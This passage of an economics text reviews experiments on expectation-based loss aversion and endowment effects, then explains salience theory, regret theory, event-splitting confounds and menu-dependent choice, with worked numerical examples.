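If η is 1 and λ is 2, these values are 15 cents and 5 cents. While her earnings are below the fixed sum, more work reduces the loss she will feel if she draws her earnings, but once they exceed it, more work increases the loss she will feel if she draws the fixed sum. A higher fixed sum should therefore keep people working longer, and many should stop exactly when their earnings reach it.

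Both things happened. The students earned €7.37 on average before stopping when the fixed sum was €3, and €9.22 when it was €7. With the lower sum, 15% stopped at exactly €3 and 3.3% at exactly €7. With the higher sum, 1.7% stopped at €3 and 16.7% at €7.

Students might have stopped at these amounts only because they kept seeing them in the instructions. To check, Abeler and colleagues gave 60 more students envelopes containing the cards "Acquired earnings" and "Acquired earnings plus 3 euros". The €3 figure appeared in the instructions just as often, but these students received their earnings either way, so working more or less could not change the size of the possible loss. Only 3.3% stopped at €3.

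The stopping pattern is better evidence than the difference in averages, which is €1.85 with a standard error of €0.92. In *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, Heffetz (2018) reports that a 2016 replication with a much larger sample reproduced the result only weakly, and that the original finding did not easily generalise to further versions of the counting task that Uri Gneezy and colleagues tried in 2017.

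### Trading under different expectations

In the usual endowment-effect experiment, a person who receives a mug both owns it and expects to keep it. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, separated ownership from expectation by giving people an object and varying the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance were more likely to want to keep the object. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, report figures from an early version of the study. Of 45 people who received a mug, 77% of those with a 10% chance of being allowed to trade it for a pen chose to keep it, compared with 44% of those with a 90% chance.

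These 45 people had seen a coin toss decide their chance of trading. The pattern was reversed among another 63 people, who could not see how the experimenters had assigned the chances. Of those with a 10% chance of trading, 38% kept the mug, compared with 71% of those with a 90% chance. This second group may have taken the chance of trading as a hint about what the mug was worth.

Heffetz and List removed ownership from the experiment. Each of 102 participants tossed a coin that assigned her a mug or a pen, and then learned that she had either a 1% or a 99% chance of choosing her gift. Otherwise she would get the assigned object. This is a stronger contrast than 10% against 90%. If η is 1, λ is 3 and people follow the best plan they will carry out (PPE), someone with a 1% or 10% chance of choosing takes an assigned mug over the pen as long as she values it at least half as much. At 90%, she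 has to value the mug at least two thirds as much as the pen. At 99%, she has to value it at least about 96% as much, so the endowment effect should nearly vanish.

The participants tended to choose the object that the coin had assigned to them, but expectations don't explain why. When the chance of choosing was 1%, people assigned a mug were 8 percentage points more likely to choose the mug than people assigned a pen. When the chance was 99%, the gap was 17 points, although the model predicts a smaller gap at 99% than at 1%. In a second experiment with 434 people, the differences were small and often opposite to the model's prediction. *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), the published version, concludes that mere assignment can affect choices but that expectations do not play a large role.

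Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, point out that varying the chance of being allowed to trade is a weak test. Someone who expects to keep her mug can do so in a personal equilibrium (PE) whatever that chance is, so PE is compatible with no response. They instead made trade compulsory with some probability. Sellers started with a mug and buyers with 10 Swiss francs, and everyone named a price knowing that the exchange might go ahead whatever price they named.

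With a 50% chance of forced exchange, a seller who hopes to keep her mug and a buyer who hopes to keep his money both expect an even chance of ending up with the mug or the money, so they should name the same price. The table gives the predicted prices for sellers and buyers who expect to keep what they have whenever they can, assuming the mug is worth $5 in consumption utility, η is 1 and λ is 3.

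| Chance of forced exchange | Seller's price | Buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| 25% | $7.00 | $3.57 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $3.57 | $7.00 |

Across experiments with 930 people, sellers asked for more than buyers offered at every probability of a forced exchange, including 75% and 99%, where the gap should have reversed. In sessions where the experimenters explained the forced exchange before showing anyone the mug, buyers' prices moved in the predicted direction, but only about half as far as the model implies. Goette and colleagues suggest that people fail to foresee how their feelings about gains and losses will change. The published 2019 version of *Randomizing Endowments* describes the same experiments more favourably, as giving "some tentative support".

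Heffetz explains the conflicting results differently, arguing that a probability becomes a reference point only once it has "sunk in", and that reading about it may not be enough. Daniel Kahneman prompted the idea in 2010 when he called one set of instructions "almost ridiculously complicated". In two exchange experiments with 480 people, Heffetz added repeated physical demonstrations of the random draw, and choices moved closer to the model's predictions. Similar demonstrations made no clear difference in two counting experiments with 127 and 120 people, so at best the idea explains only the conflicting results from exchange experiments.

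In a more recent test, Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung asked mug owners for their selling price and separately told them of a price at which they might have to sell (*Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, 2022; published in a journal in 2025). In the Kőszegi–Rabin model, a high forced price should lower an owner's asking price, because she partly expects to receive the money and going without it feels like a loss. Rutledge and colleagues found an effect in this direction.

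### Measuring λ before changing expectations

All these tests assume that participants are loss-averse. In the counting task, a higher fixed sum should make someone with a λ below 1 work less, the opposite of what Abeler and colleagues predicted. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses first, then tested whether it predicted her response to a change in expectations.

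Their labour-supply study had 500 participants at the University of California, San Diego. Each decided how many rows of blurry Greek text she would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Ten rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row. The other twenty depended on chance but had the same averages, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. With η set to 1, the model values another row at

average rate − 0.25 × (λ − 1) × (high rate − low rate).

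An even chance of 10 or 30 cents is equivalent to a fixed rate of 15 cents if λ is 2 and 22.5 cents if λ is 0.5. Loss-averse people should therefore offer less work when pay is uncertain, and gain-seeking people should offer more. Comparing a person's answers for fixed and uncertain rates gives an estimate of her λ.

The researchers could estimate λ for 453 people. The median was 1.66, and 29% of the estimates were below 1. These estimates are rough. Almost a third sat at the limits of 0 and 3 the researchers had imposed, and for half of the participants they could not distinguish loss aversion from gain-seeking with statistical confidence.

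Each participant then made two more decisions. In both, she had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. In the low-expectations condition, she also had a 45% chance of getting nothing and a 5% chance of getting $20, however much she worked. The high-expectations condition swapped these two chances. Gneezy and colleagues had already worked out what the model predicts when such chances change. The value of one more row, before subtracting the effort, is as follows.

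| λ | Low expectations | High expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents |

On average, people offered about 26% more work when expectations were high. As predicted, people with a higher λ responded more strongly, although the correlation was only 0.18. With other differences between people held constant, an increase of 1 in λ went with a response about 10 percentage points larger. Adding the individual measurements raised the explained share of the variation in effort from 3% to about 40%, but much of this increase came from estimates of how burdensome each person found the work, not from λ.

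Under the model, gain-seeking participants should have worked less when expectations were high, but their average response was slightly positive, and more of them increased their effort than reduced it. Loss-averse participants responded in the predicted direction, but less than their λ implied. Errors in measuring λ would weaken the relationship between λ and the response to expectations, and would put some loss-averse people in the gain-seeking group, but there would have to be many such errors to turn a negative average positive. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that something other than expectations, such as attention or a slow-moving reference point, probably also affects effort.

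### How an average can hide opposite responses

The exchange study better illustrates why individual differences matter. The researchers ran it in Bonn with 607 people in 2015 and again with 417 in 2018, after registering their predictions. Each participant found one of two objects in her cubicle, such as a thermos when the alternative was a picnic mat. She rated how much she liked and wanted each object and said which she would rather keep. The researchers classed participants as more loss-averse if they favoured the assigned object more strongly than other participants did. By this measure, 24% were gain-seeking.

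Some participants may simply have liked thermoses, so the second part used a different pair of objects, a USB stick and a set of erasable pens. The researchers also reversed the order of the pairs in other sessions. Liking thermoses gives someone no reason to respond in a particular way to new expectations about a USB stick.

In the low-expectations condition, participants could freely keep the new object or exchange it. In the high-expectations condition, anyone who chose to keep it still had a 50% chance of having to exchange it. Trying to keep a USB stick therefore gave an even chance of the stick or the pens, while exchanging it guaranteed the pens. Under CPE, someone with a λ of 1.5 would try to keep the stick only if she valued it at least 1.67 times as much as the pens, whereas someone with a λ of 0.5 would try to keep it even if she valued it only 0.6 times as much.

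About 38% of participants chose to exchange in each condition, so the average effect of expectations was zero, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that expectations had no effect. But the response rose steadily with λ:

change in the share exchanging = −0.34 + 0.22λ.

Raising expectations reduced exchange by about 23 percentage points at a λ of 0.5 and increased it by about 10 points at a λ of 2.

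The responses cancelled out even though most participants were loss-averse. This can happen in the model because gain-seeking people can respond more strongly than loss-averse people. If three quarters of a group become 10 percentage points more likely to exchange and one quarter become 30 points less likely, the average change is zero. The average effect can therefore differ a good deal from the effect on the average person.

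Opposite responses shrink the average effect even if they are equally strong. With a quarter of participants responding in the opposite direction, the average effect is half of what it would be if everyone were loss-averse, and detecting it takes about four times as many people. If about half of the American public is gain-seeking, as Chapman and colleagues found with gambles, a similar experiment on a representative sample might show no average effect.

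Campos-Mercade and colleagues think this explains the conflicting results of earlier studies. This is plausible, but nobody can check it directly because the earlier experimenters did not measure λ in advance. It also doesn't explain on its own why Ericson and Fuster found a large effect and Heffetz and List found none. Either the two groups of participants had different mixes of attitudes, or a weak average effect differed by chance. Chance is a reasonable guess because Ericson and Fuster's early figures come from only 45 people.

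Several details of the exchange study also do not fit the model. The response changes from negative to positive at a λ of about 1.5 rather than the predicted 1, and five of the eleven groups of loss-averse participants did not show a positive response. When exchange was free, people tended to keep what they had, and this tendency was stronger among people with a higher λ, whereas CPE predicts that they would choose whichever object they liked better.

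Much of the relationship between λ and the response comes from that condition. An increase of 1 in λ lowered the chance of exchanging by 14 percentage points when people were free to choose, and raised it by 8 points when the experimenters might force an exchange. CPE predicts only the 8-point increase, whereas PE allows λ to affect choices in both conditions. A general reluctance to part with an assigned object could produce the 14-point decrease even if expectations had no effect. But it would not explain why people with a high λ became more willing to exchange when they might have to, and this reversal is the study's best evidence that expectations matter.

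### How far a measured λ carries over

Of the three conditions for a stable function, these experiments most directly test whether parameters carry over to new contexts. In the exchange study, λ carried over from hypothetical statements about one pair of objects to a real choice between two others. In the labour-supply study, it carried over from one set of pay schemes to another. Curve-fitting cannot explain this, because the researchers estimated λ without using the choices they were trying to predict.

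Participants' λ did not carry over from gambles to work. The 500 participants in the labour-supply study also made 42 choices about money lotteries. By these choices, 28% of them were gain-seeking, almost the same share as by their work decisions, but they were often different people. The correlation between the two estimates of λ was only 0.09, and the λ from lotteries did not predict how participants' effort responded to expectations. This agrees with the surveys in which λ for gambles was unrelated to the gap between selling and buying prices. To predict how a worker will respond to a new bonus scheme, a modeller should measure the worker's λ with decisions about work.

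Each participant made all of her choices in a single session, so these studies provide no evidence about whether the same λ would predict her response a year later. The experimenter can describe the context in advance, because the probabilities are set before anyone chooses. But if Heffetz is right about exchange, the description also has to include how people learned those probabilities, since the same 1% chance may affect someone who has watched the draw repeatedly but not someone who has only read about it.

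The model also rules out some behaviour, including the extra effort that many gain-seeking participants offered when expectations were high. Both studies are consistent with the weaker claim that the response to higher expectations increases with λ. A modeller can use this claim to predict which of two people will respond more, but she would need data from the same task to predict whether either will work more or less.

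## Computing and testing choices under salience theory

Salience theory explains shifting choices by how the available options compare with each other, rather than by a reference point the person brings to the choice, such as an expectation or a mug she already owns. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) proposes that people notice a payoff most when it differs sharply from what the other option would have paid, and that they give such payoffs too much weight. Under this theory, the same person takes gambles whose upside stands out and avoids those whose downside does.

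### From payoffs to decision weights

To apply the theory, a modeller lists the states of the world, meaning the different ways the uncertainty could turn out, with the probability of each state and what both options pay in it. If one option pays x and the other pays y, the state's salience is a measure of how strongly that pair of payoffs draws attention. Bordalo and colleagues often use the formula

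σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. Any function with the following two properties would give their main results.

- *Ordering.* If the payoffs in one state lie between the payoffs in another, the state with the wider gap is more salient.
- *Diminishing sensitivity.* Adding the same amount to two positive payoffs makes the state less salient. With θ = 0.1, a state where the options pay $10 and $0 has a salience of 0.99, while one where they pay $110 and $100 has a salience of only 0.05.

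The person ranks the states from the most salient, which has rank 1, to the least, with ties sharing a rank. She then replaces each state's probability p with a decision weight:

weight = p × δ^rank / (sum of p × δ^rank over all states).

The parameter δ is above 0 and at most 1. If δ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities and she maximises expected utility. The lower δ is, the more she neglects the less salient states. When there are two options, both use the same weights. If each dollar is worth the same to her, she therefore prefers the option paying x when

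sum of p × δ^rank × (x − y) > 0.

### The Allais problem

Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility in 1953. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, a risky option has a 33% chance of paying $2,500, a 66% chance of paying z dollars, and a 1% chance of paying nothing. A safer option has a 34% chance of paying $2,400 and a 66% chance of paying z dollars. Because both options have the same chance of paying z, its value should not affect the choice of someone who maximises expected utility. But most people take the safer option when z is $2,400, which guarantees them $2,400, and the risky option when z is $0.

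When z is $2,400, there are three states. The last column leaves out one factor of δ that all the terms share.

| Risky option pays | Safer option pays | Probability | Rank | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 × (−2,400) = −24 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.33 | 2 | δ × 0.33 × 100 = 33δ |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | 0.66 | 3 | 0 |

A person chooses the safer option if −24 + 33δ is negative, which means δ is below 24/33, or about 0.73. If δ is 0.7, the sum is −24 + 23.1 = −0.9. The 1% chance of getting nothing then has a weight of 1.8%, which lowers the perceived value of the risky option from $2,409 to about $2,398.

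When z is $0, both options can pay nothing. The usual wording describes no connection between the two gambles, so Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat them as independent, which gives four states.

| Risky option pays | Safer option pays | Probability | Rank | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $0 | 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.2178 | 1 | 544.50 |
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.67 × 0.34 = 0.2278 | 2 | −546.72δ |
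| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.33 × 0.34 = 0.1122 | 3 | 11.22δ² |
| $0 | $0 | 0.67 × 0.66 = 0.4422 | 4 | 0 |

If δ is 0.7, the sum is 544.50 − 382.70 + 5.50, or about 167, so the person chooses the risky option. A person with this δ therefore makes both of the common choices.

Prospect theory can also explain these choices, by assuming that people give too much weight to the 1% chance of getting nothing when the alternative is a sure thing. The two theories make different predictions if one draw determines the payoffs of both gambles. Suppose there are 100 tickets. Ticket 1 pays nothing under the risky option and $2,400 under the safer one, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and $2,400 respectively, and the other 66 pay z either way. Each option's payoffs and probabilities are unchanged, so prospect theory predicts the same choices as before. In salience theory, the 66 tickets contribute nothing to the sum,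 which is −24 + 33δ whatever z is. Someone with a δ of 0.7 now takes the safer option even when z is $0.

Bordalo and colleagues gave people this version with both values of z. Of these people, 73% chose the safer option both times, and 7% chose the risky option both times. Only 9% showed the usual Allais pattern, and 11% showed its reverse.

Allais also found that people reverse their preference when both chances of winning shrink by the same proportion. Most people prefer a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, but prefer a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. When the gambles are independent and the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, salience theory predicts that people choose the gamble with the smaller prize if its probability is at least 2/(2 + δ). For δ = 0.7, the cutoff is 74%, which fits both choices.

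### How much depends on the ranks

When z is $0 and the gambles are independent, the two most salient states have almost identical salience, about 0.99996 each, but the second-ranked state gets only 70% as much weight relative to its probability. Bordalo and colleagues use ranks for convenience and also suggest a smooth version, in which the weights depend on the salience values themselves. With δ at 0.7 and θ at 0.1, the smooth version still produces both Allais choices, but the risky option's perceived lead at z = $0 shrinks from about $286 to about $7.

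Ranking can also make an option less attractive when its payoffs improve. Someone with a δ of 0.75 takes the risky option when z is $2,400, because −24 + 24.75 is positive. If the $2,500 prize rises to $2,501 on half of the winning tickets, the $2,501 state takes rank 2 and the $2,500 state drops to rank 3. The sum falls to −24 + 12.50 + 9.28 = −2.22, so she switches to the safer option. The smooth version is better suited to problems with many similar payoffs.

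The values 0.7 and 0.1 come from a rough fit to another experiment by Bordalo and colleagues, in which people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff that could pay $20 less. When the gamble had a 5% chance of winning, 20% of people took it if the sure amount was $20, and 65% if it was $2,100. This fits diminishing sensitivity, since losing $20 stands out more when it leaves a person with nothing. The theory fits the direction of these changes better than it fits the choices themselves. With a sure amount of $100 and a 40% chance of winning, the gain is more salient than the loss, so everyone with linear utility should gamble, but only 22% did.

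Salience also affects how much loss aversion to infer from a refused bet. In a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, the gain is more salient under the formula above. Someone with a δ of 0.7 therefore refuses the bet only if her loss-aversion coefficient λ is above 2/0.7, or about 2.86. An experimenter who left out salience would put the cutoff at 2.

### Joint payoffs and the loss of transitivity

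In salience theory, the context includes the joint distribution of payoffs, which is the probability of each combination of payoffs across the options. If a modeller knows how people think the payoffs are related, she can describe this distribution before the choice, so the theory meets the first condition for a stable function.

*Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) shows that transitivity is the axiom of expected utility that has to be relaxed for choices to depend in this way on how payoffs coincide. In Lanzani's framework, someone with transitive preferences maximises expected utility and ignores how the payoffs coincide. A limited form of independence still holds, although the Allais choices are usually taken as a failure of the Independence Axiom. A payoff that both options give in the same state still cancels out.

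Choices can form a cycle, for example when δ is 0.75, θ is 2, and the options are a 75% chance of $10, a 7.5% chance of $100, and $8 for certain. The two gambles are independent.

| Choice | Sum for the first option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of $10, or 7.5% chance of $100 | −1.88 + 5.20 − 2.85 = 0.48 | takes the chance of $10 |
| 7.5% chance of $100, or $8 | 6.90 − 5.55 = 1.35 | takes the chance of $100 |
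| $8, or 75% chance of $10 | 2.00 − 1.13 = 0.88 | takes the $8 |

When she compares each gamble with a sure $8, the prize stands out most in the $100 gamble and the chance of getting nothing stands out most in the $10 gamble. When she compares the two gambles directly, she chooses the $10 gamble because it gives her a greater chance of winning.

Her choice from all three options is still well defined. Bordalo and colleagues suggest comparing each payoff with the other options' average payoff in the same state. The $100 gamble is then worth about $11.10 to her, the sure payment $8 and the $10 gamble about $6.90, so she takes the $100 gamble. She would turn it down if the $10 gamble were the only alternative. Like Larry's choices, hers come from fixed parameters, but no single ranking of the options fits them all.

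*Salience and Consumer Choice*, published by the same economists in 2013, applies the theory to consumers. It replaces states with attributes such as quality and price, and an attribute stands out when it is far from the average on the menu. Suppose a shop in town sells a plain travel pillow for $10 and a better one for $20, and a traveller values their quality at $30 and $40. With θ at 0, the better pillow's price has a salience of 5/35 = 0.14 and its quality 5/75 = 0.07. Price also stands out for the plain pillow, so she discounts quality. If δ is 0.7, the better pillow is worth 28 − 20 = 8 to her and the plain one 21 − 10 = 11, so she buys the plain one. At the airport, both cost $25 more. The $10 difference is less striking at these prices, so quality now stands out and she discounts price. The better pillow is worth 40 − 31.5 = 8.5 and the plain one 30 − 24.5 = 5.5, so she buys the better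 one. Without salience, she would be indifferent between the pillows in both places.

### The same choices from regret

Decades before salience theory, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had built a theory of risky choice on the same comparisons. In their regret theory, published in 1982, a person judges the probabilities correctly but cares about how she will feel when she finds out what the other option would have paid. She chooses the option paying x over the one paying y if

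sum of p × Ψ(x, y) ≥ 0,

where Ψ(x, y) is the net advantage of getting x and missing y over getting y and missing x. The key assumption is that one large regret outweighs two smaller ones that cover the same distance. In symbols, if x is more than y and y is more than z, then Ψ(x, z) is greater than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, show that the smooth version of salience theory has the same form, with

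Ψ(x, y) = f(σ(x, y)) × (v(x) − v(y)).

Here v is the value of a payoff, and f is an increasing function that turns salience into weight. Ordering gives the widest gap the highest salience and therefore the largest multiplier. With the smooth weights used above, the gap between $0 and $100 counts for 143, while the gaps from $0 to $50 and from $50 to $100 count for 71 and 56, a total of 127. Salience theory therefore implies the key assumption of regret theory.

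Herweg and Müller prove that the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory, and that salience theory is a special case of a more general regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1987. For a common version of the original regret theory, they give a formula that converts a person's degree of regret aversion into a value of δ. We therefore often cannot tell from choices between two options whether someone dreads regret or overweights striking payoffs. The same problem arose with disappointment and pessimism in one version of the Kőszegi–Rabin model.

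Showing people an option they can't choose might distinguish salience theory from regret theory, because the option can attract attention but nobody can regret passing it up. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) describes an experiment by Frydman and Mormann in which adding such an option changed how people evaluated the others. When Frydman and Mormann estimated salience theory separately for each participant, only about half overweighted salient states.

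### Sorting people into types

Bruhin and colleagues compared salience theory with prospect theory in an experiment. Participants saw each pair of gambles twice, once with independent payoffs and once with payoffs that depended on each other. If people evaluate each gamble by itself, as in prospect theory, Allais patterns should be equally common in both cases. If they follow salience theory, the patterns should disappear when the payoffs depend on each other. The patterns were more than twice as common with independent payoffs, but they also occurred with dependent ones, so neither theory could describe everyone.

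The researchers then fitted a statistical model with three types of people and assigned each participant to the type that best fitted her choices. They classified 38% as prospect-theory types, 34% as salience types and 28% as expected-utility types. Because they fixed the three types in advance, salience theory fits the 34% better than the other two theories do, but some other rule might fit them better still.

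The classification did predict answers that were not used to fit the model. Participants also chose between additional gambles and later valued each one separately, which can produce preference reversals. The salience types reversed about 1.5 times as often as the other two types, and the model accurately predicted the frequencies for all three. The results also suggested that the other option has a stronger influence when people compare a gamble with a sure amount than when they compare two gambles. A δ estimated from choices between gambles may therefore be too high for predicting when someone will take a sure payment.

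### Why the number of columns matters

Experimenters usually show people the states as columns in a table. When one draw determines the outcome of both Allais gambles, the table needs three columns. When the gambles are independent and z is $0, it needs four, which changes how often each payoff appears.

| | One draw (columns for 1%, 33% and 66%) | Independent (columns for 22%, 23%, 11% and 44%) |
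|---|---|---|
| Risky option | $0, $2,500, $0 | $2,500, $0, $2,500, $0 |
| Safer option | $2,400, $2,400, $0 | $0, $2,400, $2,400, $0 |

Someone who ignores the probabilities and averages each option's payoffs across the columns makes the same choices that salience theory predicts for someone with a δ of 0.7, although she pays no attention to salience or to how the payoffs coincide. In the table for one draw, the risky option averages $833 and the safer one $1,600, so she takes the safer one. In the other table, the averages are $1,250 and $1,200, so she takes the risky one. If z is $2,400, the averages are $1,633 and $2,400, so she takes the safer one.

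In salience theory, splitting a column without changing its payoffs should not affect choices. Suppose an experimenter splits the 33% column of the first table into columns of 11% and 22%, both showing $2,500 against $2,400. The two new columns have the same salience, so they share a rank, and their contributions, 11δ and 22δ, add up to the original 33δ. If people respond to the split anyway, an experimenter who changes both the correlation and the number of columns cannot tell which change affected the choices. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed in 1993 that early tests of regret theory had this problem. They called the effect of the extra columns an event-splitting effect, and once they controlled for it, the evidence for regret theory became much weaker.

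Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting*, found the same problem in the newer tests by Bordalo and colleagues and by Bruhin and colleagues. They gave 296 students in Beijing three Allais problems. About half saw three columns for correlated payoffs and four for independent ones, much as in the earlier tests. The rest saw five columns in both cases, with the same probabilities and with each payoff appearing equally often.

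In the first group, making the payoffs independent produced many more Allais patterns in all three problems. The table shows the results for the group that always saw five columns, given as the share of people with the Allais pattern minus the share with its reverse.

| Problem | Correlated payoffs | Independent payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 125, 1% of 0, against 34% of 120 | 16% | 27% |
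| 25% chance of 95, 5% of 5, against 30% of 76 | 11% | 9.5% |
| 30% chance of 145, 10% of 22, against 40% of 104 | 16% | 3% |

On average across the three problems, correlation had almost no effect, while the change in columns raised the share of Allais patterns by 34 percentage points. In the first problem, a scaled-down version of the one Bordalo and colleagues used, correlation still had an effect of 11 points in the predicted direction. In the third, it had an effect of 14 points in the opposite direction, although salience theory predicts the same direction for all three.

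Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested pairs of gambles with the same average and variance. For example, one gamble paid 135 with a 64% chance and 60 otherwise, while the other paid 81 with a 64% chance and 156 otherwise. Salience theory predicts that people will choose the second kind of gamble more often when one gamble tends to pay well while the other pays badly, and an earlier study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found this effect. Loewenfeld and Zheng could not reproduce it, even with the original columns. Three research teams have now run versions of this test with the number of columns held fixed, and none has found the predicted effect.

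These results make it doubtful that the 34% whom Bruhin and colleagues classified as salience types were responding to salience. Some may have been giving extra weight to payoffs that appeared more than once. The group's higher rate of preference reversals still suggests that the classification captured a real difference between people.

### Sensitivity in the opposite direction

Showing the same combination of payoffs in several columns may itself affect people, so Loewenfeld and Zheng designed a simpler test. They report it in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives detailed results from an earlier version. One of the choices was between these lotteries, with three equally likely states:

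| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Lottery B | 0 | 101 | 53 |

Each lottery offers the same three payoffs with the same probabilities, so someone who evaluates them separately is indifferent between them. Lottery A pays 101 more than the other lottery in one state, and 53 and 48 less in the other two. Without the common probability factor, the salience sum for A is 101 − 53δ − 48δ², which is positive for every δ below 1. Salience theory and regret theory both predict that people choose A.

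In three experiments with about 900 people, participants tended to choose lotteries like B instead. In the standard display, they chose lotteries like A 48% of the time in the laboratory experiment, and 45% and 39% in the two online experiments. Some kept choosing lotteries like B when it cost them money. When the researchers raised every payoff of one lottery by up to 18% of the average payoff, participants in the standard display chose the worse lottery 15% of the time if the better one was like B, and 27% if the better one was like A.

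Loewenfeld sorted the participants in the second online experiment into groups without defining the groups in advance. About 49% ignored how the payoffs coincided, 17% strongly favoured lotteries like B, 21% weakly favoured them, and 13% seemed to choose at random. No group followed salience or regret theory.

Defenders of salience theory can partly answer this objection. Bordalo and colleagues noticed that their formula gives odd results when two gambles are rearrangements of each other, and they assume that people recognise such gambles as identical before applying the weights. The many participants who ignored the arrangement are therefore no evidence against the theory. The participants who consistently favoured B are harder to explain, because anyone who saw that the gambles were identical would have had no reason to prefer one.

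The display explains part of the preference for B. In one version, the two lotteries paid the same in every state, but the table lined up their payoffs as if they were A and B. Participants chose the one laid out like A 46% of the time. In another version, the lotteries differed as A and B do, but each column showed the same payoff for both, so people had to look across columns to compare payoffs in the same state. They chose A 43% of the time. People therefore seem to respond both to which payoffs appear next to each other and to which payoffs occur together. To predict their choices, a modeller needs to know how the table was laid out as well as the joint distribution of payoffs.

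At least two rules could explain the preference for B. People may give large gaps less weight than smaller gaps that add up to the same amount, the reverse of what regret theory assumes. Or they may choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay more, and B pays more in two of the three states. The rules can lead to different choices if all of A's payoffs rise by 20. B still pays more in two states, so someone following the second rule still chooses it, while someone following the first might switch to A. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a laboratory experiment to find out which explanation is right.

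Neither rule explains the original Allais choices, which many people make when no table shows them how the payoffs coincide. Prospect theory might explain them, and Loewenfeld suggests that recent models of inattention and belief updating might do so without giving up transitivity. If so, we may need one description of a person's preferences for gambles presented separately and another for gambles laid out state by state.

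## Modelling choices that depend on the menu

In salience theory, the other options on a menu matter because they determine which payoffs stand out. Adding options can also change a choice for other reasons. Suppose a person chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates WARP whatever the options are. People choose this way for at least four reasons, and each requires a different model.

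### Four reasons for the same pattern

The diner in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant switches from chicken to steak because frog's legs on the menu give him information about the kitchen.

In an example by Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit bowl and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the bowl had held two apples, he would have taken one. The second apple changes what taking an apple means, even though he learns nothing about the first apple from it.

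Adding an option can also change which of the others people choose. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered some people a choice between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and 21% took the $33 gamble. A second group could also choose a 28% chance of $30, which is plainly worse than the $33 gamble. In this group, 37% took the $33 gamble. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. The inferior option is the decoy, and the option it resembles is the target.

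Finally, an extra option can change what people notice. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a shop with two aisles and a customer who looks only at the first, which holds two products. Call three of the products muesli, oats and bran, from her most to least preferred. Bran goes in the first aisle whenever it is in stock, and muesli goes there only if there is room left. When the shop has just muesli and oats, she sees both and takes the muesli. When bran arrives, bran and oats fill the first aisle and the muesli moves to the second, so she takes the oats.

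| What the extra option changes | Choice without it | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | c({steak, chicken}) = chicken | c({steak, chicken, frog's legs}) = steak |
| Meaning | c({apple, nothing}) = nothing | c({apple, second apple, nothing}) = apple |
| Comparison | c({$12 gamble, $33 gamble}) = $12 gamble | c({$12 gamble, $33 gamble, $30 gamble}) = $33 gamble |
| Attention | c({muesli, oats}) = muesli | c({muesli, oats, bran}) = oats |

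The choices have the same form in every row, so a researcher cannot infer the reason from them, but can learn more by keeping the menu fixed and changing something else. The diner should order steak if a friend tells him the chef is excellent, and the customer should buy muesli if someone points to the other aisle. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) extends the apple story in this way. Mike, a guest, leaves the last apple in the bowl but would accept it from the host. When a drunk guest hands it to him and shouts "to hell with good manners", he refuses. The menu is an apple or nothing each time, so a function of the menu alone cannot describe Mike's choices either.

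If a decoy works by comparison, it should still work when it has sold out, as long as people can see it. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Soltani and colleagues in which decoys that nobody could choose still reversed choices. This is evidence that a decoy can matter even when it is unavailable, but a visible decoy might work by drawing attention to the target rather than by comparison.

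### Redescribing the options

Someone who believes in fixed rankings can reply that Sen's guest never faced the same option twice. "The last apple" and "an apple when another is left" are different things to take. Suppose he ranks them as follows:

an apple when another is left > nothing > the last apple.

Both of his choices follow from this ranking, and WARP holds again. We can likewise treat the diner's steak as two dishes, steak from an ordinary kitchen and steak from a good one.

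This method is too permissive, because it can make any choices satisfy WARP. Suppose we attach the whole menu to each option, so that "steak from a menu of steak and chicken" differs from "steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs". No option then appears on more than one menu, and since WARP restricts choices only when menus share options, it no longer rules anything out. The three original options become nine, two for each pair and three for the full menu. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from these four menus, and for each pattern we can rank the nine options so that the four chosen ones are at the top.

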